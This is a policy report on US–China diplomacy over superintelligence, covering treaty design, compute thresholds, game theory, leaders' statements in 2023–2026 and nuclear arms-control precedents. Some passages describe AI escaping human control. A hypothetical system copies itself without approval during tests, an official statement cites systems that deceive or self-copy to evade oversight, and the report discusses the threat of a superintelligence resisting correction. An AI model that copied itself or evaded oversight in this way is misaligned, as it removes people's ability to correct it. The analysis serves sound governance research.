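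If both countries have signed a ban on superintelligence that lasts until scientists agree it would be safe, they will first argue about whether the ban covers this training run. The company says it is building a research assistant. Country B replies that such an assistant is meant to build its own successor, and that this is how superintelligence would come about. If B is right, the run is illegal, because scientists have not yet agreed. But no measurement can settle who is right, so each government could sincerely accuse the other of bad faith.

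Under the Beijing red lines, the run should not begin. The last system has already copied itself without human approval, and the company would have to show convincingly that a stronger one could not do the same, which it has no method for doing. However, country B knows only about the electricity. It will learn about the three tests only if the company, a whistleblower or an inspector reveals them.

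The compute band would allow the run to go ahead. The run's size falls inside the band, but the second condition, abilities well beyond those of earlier systems, can't be met until the system exists. The tests are supposed to come before public release, so the company could use the system for months to design the next one before any outsider examined it. If methods improved as fast as in the earlier example, training the same system would take 10^26 operations next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after, which is below the band.

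Graded responses would put conditions on the run. Choi's account gives no worked-out levels, so the three used here are only an illustration. At level 1, a company reports to its own government. At level 2, its government tells the other side, and the company pauses training at agreed points for tests. At level 3, training ends. In this example, both countries have agreed that unauthorised copying in more than 1 per cent of tests means level 2, and in more than 5 per cent means level 3. B is informed, the run starts, and it pauses for tests at 10^26 operations. If the new system copies itself in 10 tests out of 100, it has passed the 5 per cent threshold and training ends, as both sides knew in advance it would.

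This works much better than the other three, but only because the example assumed that A and B agreed on what the terms meant. If A counted copying only when a system reached computers outside the company, A would report level 1 while B thought A was hiding a level 2 case. Liu therefore has good reason to want the terms settled first.

### Whether an arbitrary line can hold

Any number chosen as a danger threshold for AI might be wrong, but Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, gave a reason to think that an arbitrary line could still work. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking 42 people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they could not talk to, and 36 said heads. Heads is no better than tails, but it usually comes first, so each person could guess that the other would guess it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

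He used the idea to explain why countries at war sometimes observe limits. Both sides in the Second World War had poison gas but made little use of it on the battlefield. Everyone can understand a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, but a rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which enemies who were hardly speaking could not have settled.

For AI, 10^26 has some of the same appeal because it is a round number and several governments have already written it into laws or draft laws. In the earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds, cooperation failed when nobody knew where disaster would begin. A focal line can't supply that knowledge, but it gives each side another reason to stop, because crossing it would show the rival that restraint is over.

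The payoffs from Roussel and colleagues' model, set out earlier, show how this could work. In one case, two evenly matched states got 0.50 each from a joint pause and −0.03 each from a joint race. Suppose that secretly going slightly over the limit would gain a state an extra 0.05, and that if its rival noticed, both would return to racing. The state should then keep to the limit if it thinks its chance of being caught is above about 9 per cent, even if neither side believes that the danger rises sharply at that limit.

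If racing is disastrous for both sides, a government that catches its rival slightly over the limit may prefer to say nothing, and the rival will then exceed it by more the next year. A sharp line helps because everyone can see that 1.1 × 10^26 is over 10^26, and a government that ignores the breach knows what it is giving up. A band ten times as wide as its lower end is much worse, because the state that is ahead will treat the top as the limit and the state behind will prefer the bottom.

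A focal point also can't help leaders who would race even if they trusted their rivals completely. Heads worked as a focal point because both players wanted to match, so neither could gain by secretly choosing tails.

An agreed limit makes people safer only if it is set below the level at which the danger begins. If catastrophe becomes likely at 10^25 operations, two governments will still be in danger if they both keep to a limit of 10^26. This is why Scher and colleagues want such a low limit. But the lower the limit, the less natural it looks to a leader who can see that ordinary products exceed it.

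As AI methods improve, a compute limit has to keep falling to restrain the same abilities, and a number that governments renegotiate every year soon stops being an obvious place to stop. Each proposal to lower it would also look like an attempt by one side to put the other at a disadvantage. Governments could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a schedule at the start, such as lowering the limit by two-thirds every January unless both sides vote to keep it. Each side would then know next year's limit and know that the other knew it too.

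## What leaders have said and signed, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have signed declarations about AI's dangers, opened talks and promised to warn each other of accidents, but they have not agreed on any limit for AI or on a schedule for lowering one. When two rivals publish the same words, each learns what the other will admit to it. They learn much less when one describes what the other thinks, and much of the record from 2026 consists of such descriptions.

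### From Bletchley to the Security Council

In November 2023, ministers and officials from 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable AI models. They also recognised that unintended problems of control could create substantial risks, and that nobody fully understood what these models could do. The United States and China both signed. The declaration probably goes further in describing the danger than any other text both countries have signed, but it sets no limit and commits nobody to slow down.

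At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU, but not China, signed a statement that came closer to a threshold. They said they would try to identify the level at which risks from AI would be severe if no one reduced them. One of their examples was a system that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but this time the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The summits' titles also dropped the word "safety". The Bletchley meeting was the AI Safety Summit, the Paris one was the AI Action Summit, and the one in New Delhi in February 2026 was the AI Impact Summit.

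The most precise joint statement by the United States and China came from a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Peru in November 2024. They affirmed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted AI to make that decision and neither can inspect the other's command systems to check. Still, each government knows that the other has published the same statement, which is not true of most later statements.

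Chinese diplomats at the United Nations have often talked about controlling AI. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, called for ensuring "that mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's collection of Chinese statements. In July 2025 Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, called for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". Neither man specified a level of danger at which AI should be stopped.

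In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member international scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion between governments. The panel could act as the mediator described earlier, but the American government is unlikely to treat its findings as authoritative. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

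On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the UN Security Council that AI could endanger everyone, according to the Associated Press. The briefing was public, and the powers that matter most, China, Russia and the United States, are all permanent members, so it became common knowledge among them that two leading developers had given this warning. The briefing did not show whether any government believed the warning, because no government had to endorse it.

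### One agreement in two texts

Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day of that briefing. He and Trump had agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should talk about AI, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last official meeting on the subject had been in May 2024, more than two years before the visit. American officials called that meeting "candid and constructive" and Chinese officials called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

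Officials made contact again over the summer, when Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Both countries signed a set of principles for emerging technologies there, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. The two countries held their first formal AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the talks on trade and AI "very successful".

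At the end of the state visit, each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* is Xinhua's (2026) version of the Chinese account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American one.

| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
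| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two texts agree in substance, so each government has acknowledged to the other that AI carries risks worth discussing and that some incidents may call for a warning. Neither text defines an incident or mentions loss of control. The dialogue is seventh in the Chinese list of eight results.

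The US and China published different names for the technology. The White House stated that the presidents had agreed to use "SI" instead of "AI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported. Its own text kept "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that readers should infer little about Xi's views from an American description of them, even an official one.

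Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Given his opposition to new rules, he almost certainly meant that governments should leave the industry alone, though taken literally, his words would be a call to freeze AI development. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

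### From New York to Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue so far, at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York. He said it should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The two governments were building direct channels so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) adds that he hoped to exchange standards for testing large AI models.

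Those standards may be the most useful part of the speech. If the two countries' testers used the same methods, each country could interpret the other's results. But Bessent spoke of exchanging standards, not of letting either side test the other's systems.

Two days later, a China Daily editorial welcomed the talks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, including those they rent in other countries. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

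Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue. His department also wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Beijing was therefore supposed to trust him with news of an accident while he was helping to limit China's computing power.

That needn't mean he was insincere. A government that feared any superintelligence, including its own, would also have reason to limit a rival's chips. But Bessent gave a different reason. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that he told the television channel CNBC that the United States was ahead in the race and "must stay ahead", and that its laboratories were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In this account the danger comes from the rival's systems, whereas people who want a halt think the winner's systems would be dangerous too.

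In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks "and ensure that AI always remains under human control". This comes from the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, relayed by the Global Times. The same article reports remarks by Trump on the wider relationship and Taiwan, but none on AI.

At a press conference afterwards, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails" on AI, and also that "whoever wins SI wins". He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they were going to destroy trillions of dollars of value.

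### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act on its own in major military actions. If the Chinese government confirmed this, it would be a much broader commitment than the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons.

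Beijing does not seem to have confirmed the agreement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentions it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The 2026 American claim is therefore broader than the 2024 joint statement and less firmly established.

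Bessent's wording also contains two different rules. The first covers any military decision, while the second covers only major actions, without defining which actions are major. If an AI system picks out 200 targets and a commander approves the whole list in five minutes, one government might call that human control and the other might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

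Both armed forces have reasons to want the looser reading. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. Every human approval takes time, so each side has a motive to cheat first if it expects the other to cheat.

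A rule about weapons would also do little about the danger this report examines, because a company could build a superintelligence in a civilian data centre even if governments kept every missile under human command.

### Meetings held and still to come

Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the dialogue's first meeting in September, and their teams then arranged the second for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). By early December there seemed to be no public report that the second meeting had taken place, though it may have gone ahead quietly or been postponed. As far as the public can tell, the incident channel is not yet operating, since Bessent described it in November as something the governments were building.

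Experts who spoke to VOA expected little from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said America leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The game theory supports his worry, because a laggard gives up more by pausing if it still has a fair chance of winning. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Such explanations would do more to create common knowledge than the incident channel would.

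The presidents' next chance to meet was the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The planned themes were deregulation, energy security and new technologies (*Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația*, 2026). Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, had described how the Americans cut the agenda until little remained but the meeting itself. Trump and Xi had also put off import duties and the fate of their trade truce until Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

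The AI dialogue exists partly because it could use the trade talks' regular meetings and senior officials. Holding it within those talks also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt discussions about safety, and that the officials taking part know more about trade than about AI.

### Developers and legislators

The strongest warnings have come from people at AI companies, who cannot sign treaties. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. In a letter, employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace.

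In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and that researchers would have to depart from their "default path". When executives of competing AI companies express this worry, a rival government can no longer dismiss it as an outsider's. But their companies were still building more powerful systems, so the same government might conclude that the executives did not mean it.

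Neither president took up the call. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump described AI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and he has opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle it. He and six technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to press reports. It does not bind Chinese companies or set a point at which American companies must stop. The Chinese government did not want a slowdown either, and state newspapers treated the American executives' proposal as a plot to protect their lead.

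Some legislators have gone much further than their governments. After Wang's essay appeared, the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Legislators like these can eventually change what a democratic government accepts, but Ansari belongs to the opposition party, and a Chinese official would be wrong to read her words as American policy.

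### What both powers have acknowledged

The record can be sorted by who has committed themselves in public, and to what. Both the American and Chinese governments have acknowledged these points in texts of their own or in one they both signed:

- The most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm, including by accident (Bletchley, 2023).
- People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Biden and Xi, 2024).
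- AI carries risks that justify regular talks, and some incidents justify a direct warning (Trump and Xi, September 2026).

The first entry is less secure than the others. Biden's administration signed for the United States, and Trump used no comparable language about catastrophe in his reported remarks after either summit. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the present American government still holds that view.

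Officials on only one side have made these claims:

- AI must always remain under human control (Xi, in both Washington and Shenzhen).
- The presidents agreed that humans must take part in all military decisions that involve AI (Bessent).
- The presidents agreed to joint guardrails and both want moderate regulation (Trump).
- The incident channel should come with an exchange of standards for testing AI models (Bessent).

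Xi's principle could probably move to the first list if the White House wanted it to. Bessent attributes a similar position on military matters to Trump, and an American president would be very unlikely to argue that AI should escape human control. The principle is easy to accept because it leaves out how anyone would keep control and what a government should do if its scientists can't.

The third list contains what no head of government of a major power appears to have accepted in public:

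- A superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape control and ruin every state, including its builder's.
- There is a stated capability or scale of training at which development must stop.
- Their own country would stop if its rivals verifiably did the same.

Rishi Sunak came fairly close to the first of these as British prime minister. In a speech a week before the Bletchley summit, he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of AI sometimes called superintelligence. He also quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. But he told his listeners that this was not a risk to lose sleep over yet, and he did not say that current methods would lead there. Sunak accepted that catastrophe was possible, but the claim on the third list is that it is likely.

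We can also check the claim one step at a time, using the four steps set out at the start of the report. The first is that companies may succeed in building superintelligence. Trump talks as though somebody will win the race, but he uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so it isn't clear that he has taken a position on this. The second is that nobody could specify or check such a system's goals. The Bletchley signatories accepted a milder version when they wrote about problems of control and models that nobody fully understood.

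The third step is that the system could stop people from correcting it, which Sunak called unlikely. The fourth is that the harm would reach every state, whichever state built the system. The Bletchley signatories agreed that many AI risks are international, but that could mean only that hackers attack across borders. Trump's remark that whoever wins SI wins implies nearly the opposite of the fourth step.

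So the claim about current methods belongs in the third list, although governments have accepted weaker versions of some of its parts. The claim is absent from the public record, but a president might still believe it and keep quiet for any of the reasons discussed earlier, such as fear of weakening his position in negotiations. If he does, a rival can't act on his belief because it can't see it.

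### Cheap talk or groundwork

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Such statements can still be useful. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no reason to lie about which side they will take, because a lie would hurt them both. But a government that calls for restraint in AI may want other countries to hold back whether or not it plans to do so itself, a problem Aumann pointed out about stag hunts in 1990.

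In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, a state that plans to pause and a state that plans to race both do better if their rival pauses. Both therefore have a reason to say they favour restraint, so the rival can't tell from words alone what a state plans to do.

A rival should give more weight to acts that would hinder a state that intends to race than to speeches. Suppose that leader A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B intends to pause and, as in that example, needs to be 48 per cent sure before pausing too. B then gives a speech about human control. If nine in ten leaders who intended to pause would give that speech, but so would seven in ten who intended to race, A's estimate should rise only to about 36 per cent, which is still too low for A to pause. If B instead lets inspectors into its largest data centres, which six in ten pausing leaders would do but only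 one in 20 racing ones, A's estimate should rise to about 84 per cent.

By that standard the record of 2026 is discouraging. Leaders gave up almost nothing by making statements about control, guardrails and moderate regulation. The chip rule did require a sacrifice, since it took business from companies that rent out computing power and irritated Beijing just before a summit, but it points towards a race. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, by the Asia Society, argues that an endorsement from the top "produces a channel rather than a process" unless governments have agencies that can evaluate AI models, define thresholds and follow up on what leaders decide.

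The opposing view is that rivals must start with small, vague promises, because they will not make large ones to a government they have never dealt with. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss how to avoid accidents at sea. They conclude that the two countries can keep such discussions going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find the talks useful.

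That agreement's history gives some support to each view. The two governments signed it in 1998 and still use it. But it did not prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001, and China called off the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. An AI channel that worked the same way could be useful for years and still be suspended in a crisis, when the two sides would need it most.

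Talks can also change what governments can agree on later. Neither government could carry out a pause, even if both presidents wanted one, until each has someone who answers the other's calls and the two share a definition of an incident. Liu Chong's proposal for common risk terms begins with the same groundwork. Officials who share information about minor accidents may also learn how the other side judges evidence, which is the hardest of Lewis's conditions for rival governments to meet.

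How the two governments use the channel should make it clearer which view is right. If one of them reports an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies before newspapers or spies reveal it, that report will be stronger evidence than anything either president said in 2026, because a government that cared only about winning would have kept quiet.

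## Nuclear weapons and the effects of a recognised shared danger

Rival governments have been telling each other about the danger of nuclear war for some eighty years, and historians can now compare what leaders said in public with some of their diaries, cables and memoirs. Four questions help to judge whether recognising the danger together changed what anyone did:

1. Who knew of the danger, and what did they know?
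2. Which public event, if any, showed each side that the other knew?
3. What did governments do differently afterwards, and when?
4. What else could explain the change?

Physicists established early on that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so a working bomb did not in itself endanger its owner, as an uncontrolled superintelligence would. The danger to each owner came from other people's bombs. This difference between the bomb and superintelligence matters most in the earliest case.

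### A danger known in both capitals

In the autumn of 1943 the physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark to England, where officials told him about the American and British bomb project. He soon concluded that the wartime allies should agree on how to control the bomb before anyone used it, which meant telling the Soviet Union about it. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) reprints part of a July 1944 memorandum in which he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

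Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea that September. Their agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), kept the project utterly secret and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Three days later Roosevelt discussed the project with Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records Roosevelt saying that a Supreme Court judge had come to him worried about how the project would be handled after the war. Roosevelt had apparently claimed not to know what the judge was talking about. Yet Bush shared much of Bohr's view. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that by the end of the month he and his colleague James Conant were arguing that the lead would last three or four years at most and that only international agreements could bring security.

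Stalin's spies had been reporting on the secret bomb project for years. At Potsdam in July 1945, President Harry Truman mentioned to him that America had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin showed little interest, and Churchill, watching from nearby, felt sure that he had not understood. Truman and Stalin both knew about the bomb, but Truman did not realise how much Stalin knew.

A group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, had meanwhile proposed something close to a designed public event. Their report to the Secretary of War, *The "Franck Report"* (Federation of American Scientists, 1945), suggested setting off the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations. They thought Russia would fear losing Moscow and Leningrad in an instant, so only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of an agreement. They did not expect signatures to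 create that trust, so they proposed having inspectors ration uranium ore or account for every pound of it, much as some people now want inspectors to count AI chips.

The government's scientific advisers disagreed. Compton wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Instead, the bombing of Hiroshima publicly showed every government that the bomb worked and that the United States would use it.

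In June 1946 the Americans offered the United Nations a plan for international control. Its first version relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it, added penalties that no Security Council member could veto, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones, all of which were American. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further.

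By then officials of both countries had been describing the danger in front of each other for six months. But the Americans would give up their bombs only after inspections were working, and the Soviets wanted the bombs gone first. Like Hume's farmers, each side feared that if it acted first, the other would not reciprocate.

Stalin's cables suggest he was mainly concerned with appearances. He approved a promise of permanent international inspection in November 1946, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have abandoned it. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either.

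Some participants thought a smaller deal was possible. A former adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), thought that a 1947 Soviet proposal closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The Western powers rejected the proposal. Better diplomacy might have secured such a deal, but it is hard to see how it could have stopped Stalin from building a bomb. He believed that the American bomb endangered him and that his own would make him safer. Learning more about a rival's fears gives a leader with those beliefs no reason to stop. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about when Bush and Conant had said the American lead would end.

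### Whether warnings advertise power

Warning a government that a technology could destroy the world also tells it that the technology is powerful. The atomic projects provide the best evidence that such warnings backfire. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, which warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter brought the American government into nuclear research and led to the Manhattan Project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). Six years later Szilard signed the Franck report, which gave fear of a German bomb as the compelling reason for building the American one so fast.

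The German army had concluded by 1942 that an atomic bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war, and Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned because the German threat that had justified the project was gone, but his colleagues stayed.

Keeping a weapon secret can also reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Stalin then approved a modest programme but ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, which suggests that proof of the bomb's power influenced him far more than descriptions of it had. Franck and his colleagues had hoped that without such proof other nations would enter the race reluctantly and "on the basis of guesswork",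 but they admitted that hiding the bomb might also deepen mistrust.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a warning should backfire when it lowers C, the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of winning safely. If a warning triples a leader's estimate of the prize but only doubles his estimate of the harm, C falls by a third and he has more reason to race. C rises by half if his estimate of the prize doubles and his estimate of the harm triples. Einstein's letter described a large prize, a frightening rival and no harm to the builder, so one would expect it to start a race. A warning that superintelligence would ruin its own maker is different, provided the listener believes all of it.

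Some people who heard the warnings about advanced AI seem to have believed only part of them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how, from about 2021, more American officials came to fear human-level AI and to believe that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They settled on restricting China's access to advanced chips. One of the people the article connects with that policy had earlier worked on existential risk at Oxford. Chip controls can be defended as a safety measure, but China was unlikely to see them as a call for joint restraint.

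Companies also used the rivalry with China for their own purposes. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued for years that talk of an AI race is itself dangerous. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined how the story of a race, even before a real one exists, can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. China's main AI plan mentions neither human-level AI nor superintelligence, and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in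 one project. Amadori and colleagues quote a similar argument, that the race in practice is between companies based mostly in the United States.

The claim that China is racing to build superintelligence has become more accurate since Chinese companies began announcing their own plans for it. This is what one would expect if Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is right, but also if China had always meant to compete and needed time to catch up. There is some direct evidence that talk of a race does harm. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

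So the objection is strongest against warnings about a rival. Campaigners who use the threat of China to get a president's attention are taking the same risk that Szilard took. Warnings that the technology would destroy its owner are easier to defend. Nobody gave leaders an evidence-based warning of that kind about nuclear weapons until the 1980s.

### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

By 1962 John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev both knew that a nuclear war would wreck their countries. The Cuban missile crisis showed each of them how frightened the other was. Kennedy announced on television on 22 October that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. Four days later Khrushchev wrote to him that they were pulling on the two ends of a rope tied in the knot of war, and that the harder they pulled, the tighter the knot would become.

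That letter took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, he had the message read out on Moscow radio, partly because radio was faster than a diplomatic cable. The broadcast made his retreat public, but only a small circle knew that Kennedy had promised in return to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession both governments kept secret for years. The leaders had stopped because of the danger they believed in, but the real danger was greater, because Soviet troops in Cuba had around a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not learn about until 1992.

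In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed messages and was first put to serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The Cuban missile crisis is a good explanation for this change. Thomas Schelling and others had suggested such a line earlier, but neither government acted until slow messages had nearly led to war. However, the hotline did not require either government to give up any weapons.

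It is harder to say what caused the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. The public had worried about fallout since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Formal talks began in 1958 but stalled over inspections. A full ban would have needed inspectors to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviet Union never offered more than two or three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven.

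The solution was to leave out underground tests. Eisenhower had proposed this in 1959, as had Kennedy in 1961 and again in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Khrushchev accepted it in July 1963, and the negotiators then finished the treaty in about ten days. Since the offer was much the same before and after the crisis, something must have changed on the Soviet side. The shock of Cuba may have contributed, as may Kennedy's conciliatory speech of June 1963, which Soviet newspapers printed in full. However, Khrushchev had also just finished a large series of tests, and his quarrel with China, which had no bomb yet and opposed the treaty, had become open that same month. The crisis probably helped bring about agreement when it did, while fallout and the inspection problem determined what the treaty covered.

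The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more than 700 tests after signing, more than twice as many as before, almost all of them underground. By the usual estimates, the Soviet arsenal more than tripled between 1962 and 1970. After the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officials had resolved never again to face the Americans from such a weak nuclear position. Each government could easily stop testing in the air because it could test underground instead, and stopping reduced fallout at home whatever the other side did. A government that gave up a lead in AI would have no similar substitute, and any benefit would depend on what its rivals did.

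### What Reagan believed before 1983

The order of events complicates the common account that a series of scares in the autumn of 1983 turned Ronald Reagan from confrontation to peace.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes that neither side keep intermediate-range missiles |
| April 1982 | Reagan says on the radio that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought |
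| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas |
| 31 October 1983 | Scientists present nuclear winter at a conference in Washington |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds the exercise Able Archer |
| 20 November 1983 | About 100 million Americans watch *The Day After* |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan makes a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
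| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev takes power |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declare that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought |
| October 1986 | Talks in Reykjavik on deep cuts collapse |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty on intermediate-range missiles |

Reagan used the famous sentence eighteen months before any of those frights, and he had proposed the substance of the 1987 treaty in 1981. Many people at the time thought the proposal was a ploy, because it asked Moscow to scrap missiles it had already deployed in exchange for American ones that weren't yet in Europe. But Reagan had long been horrified by nuclear weapons, so the events of 1983 can't have given him that fear.

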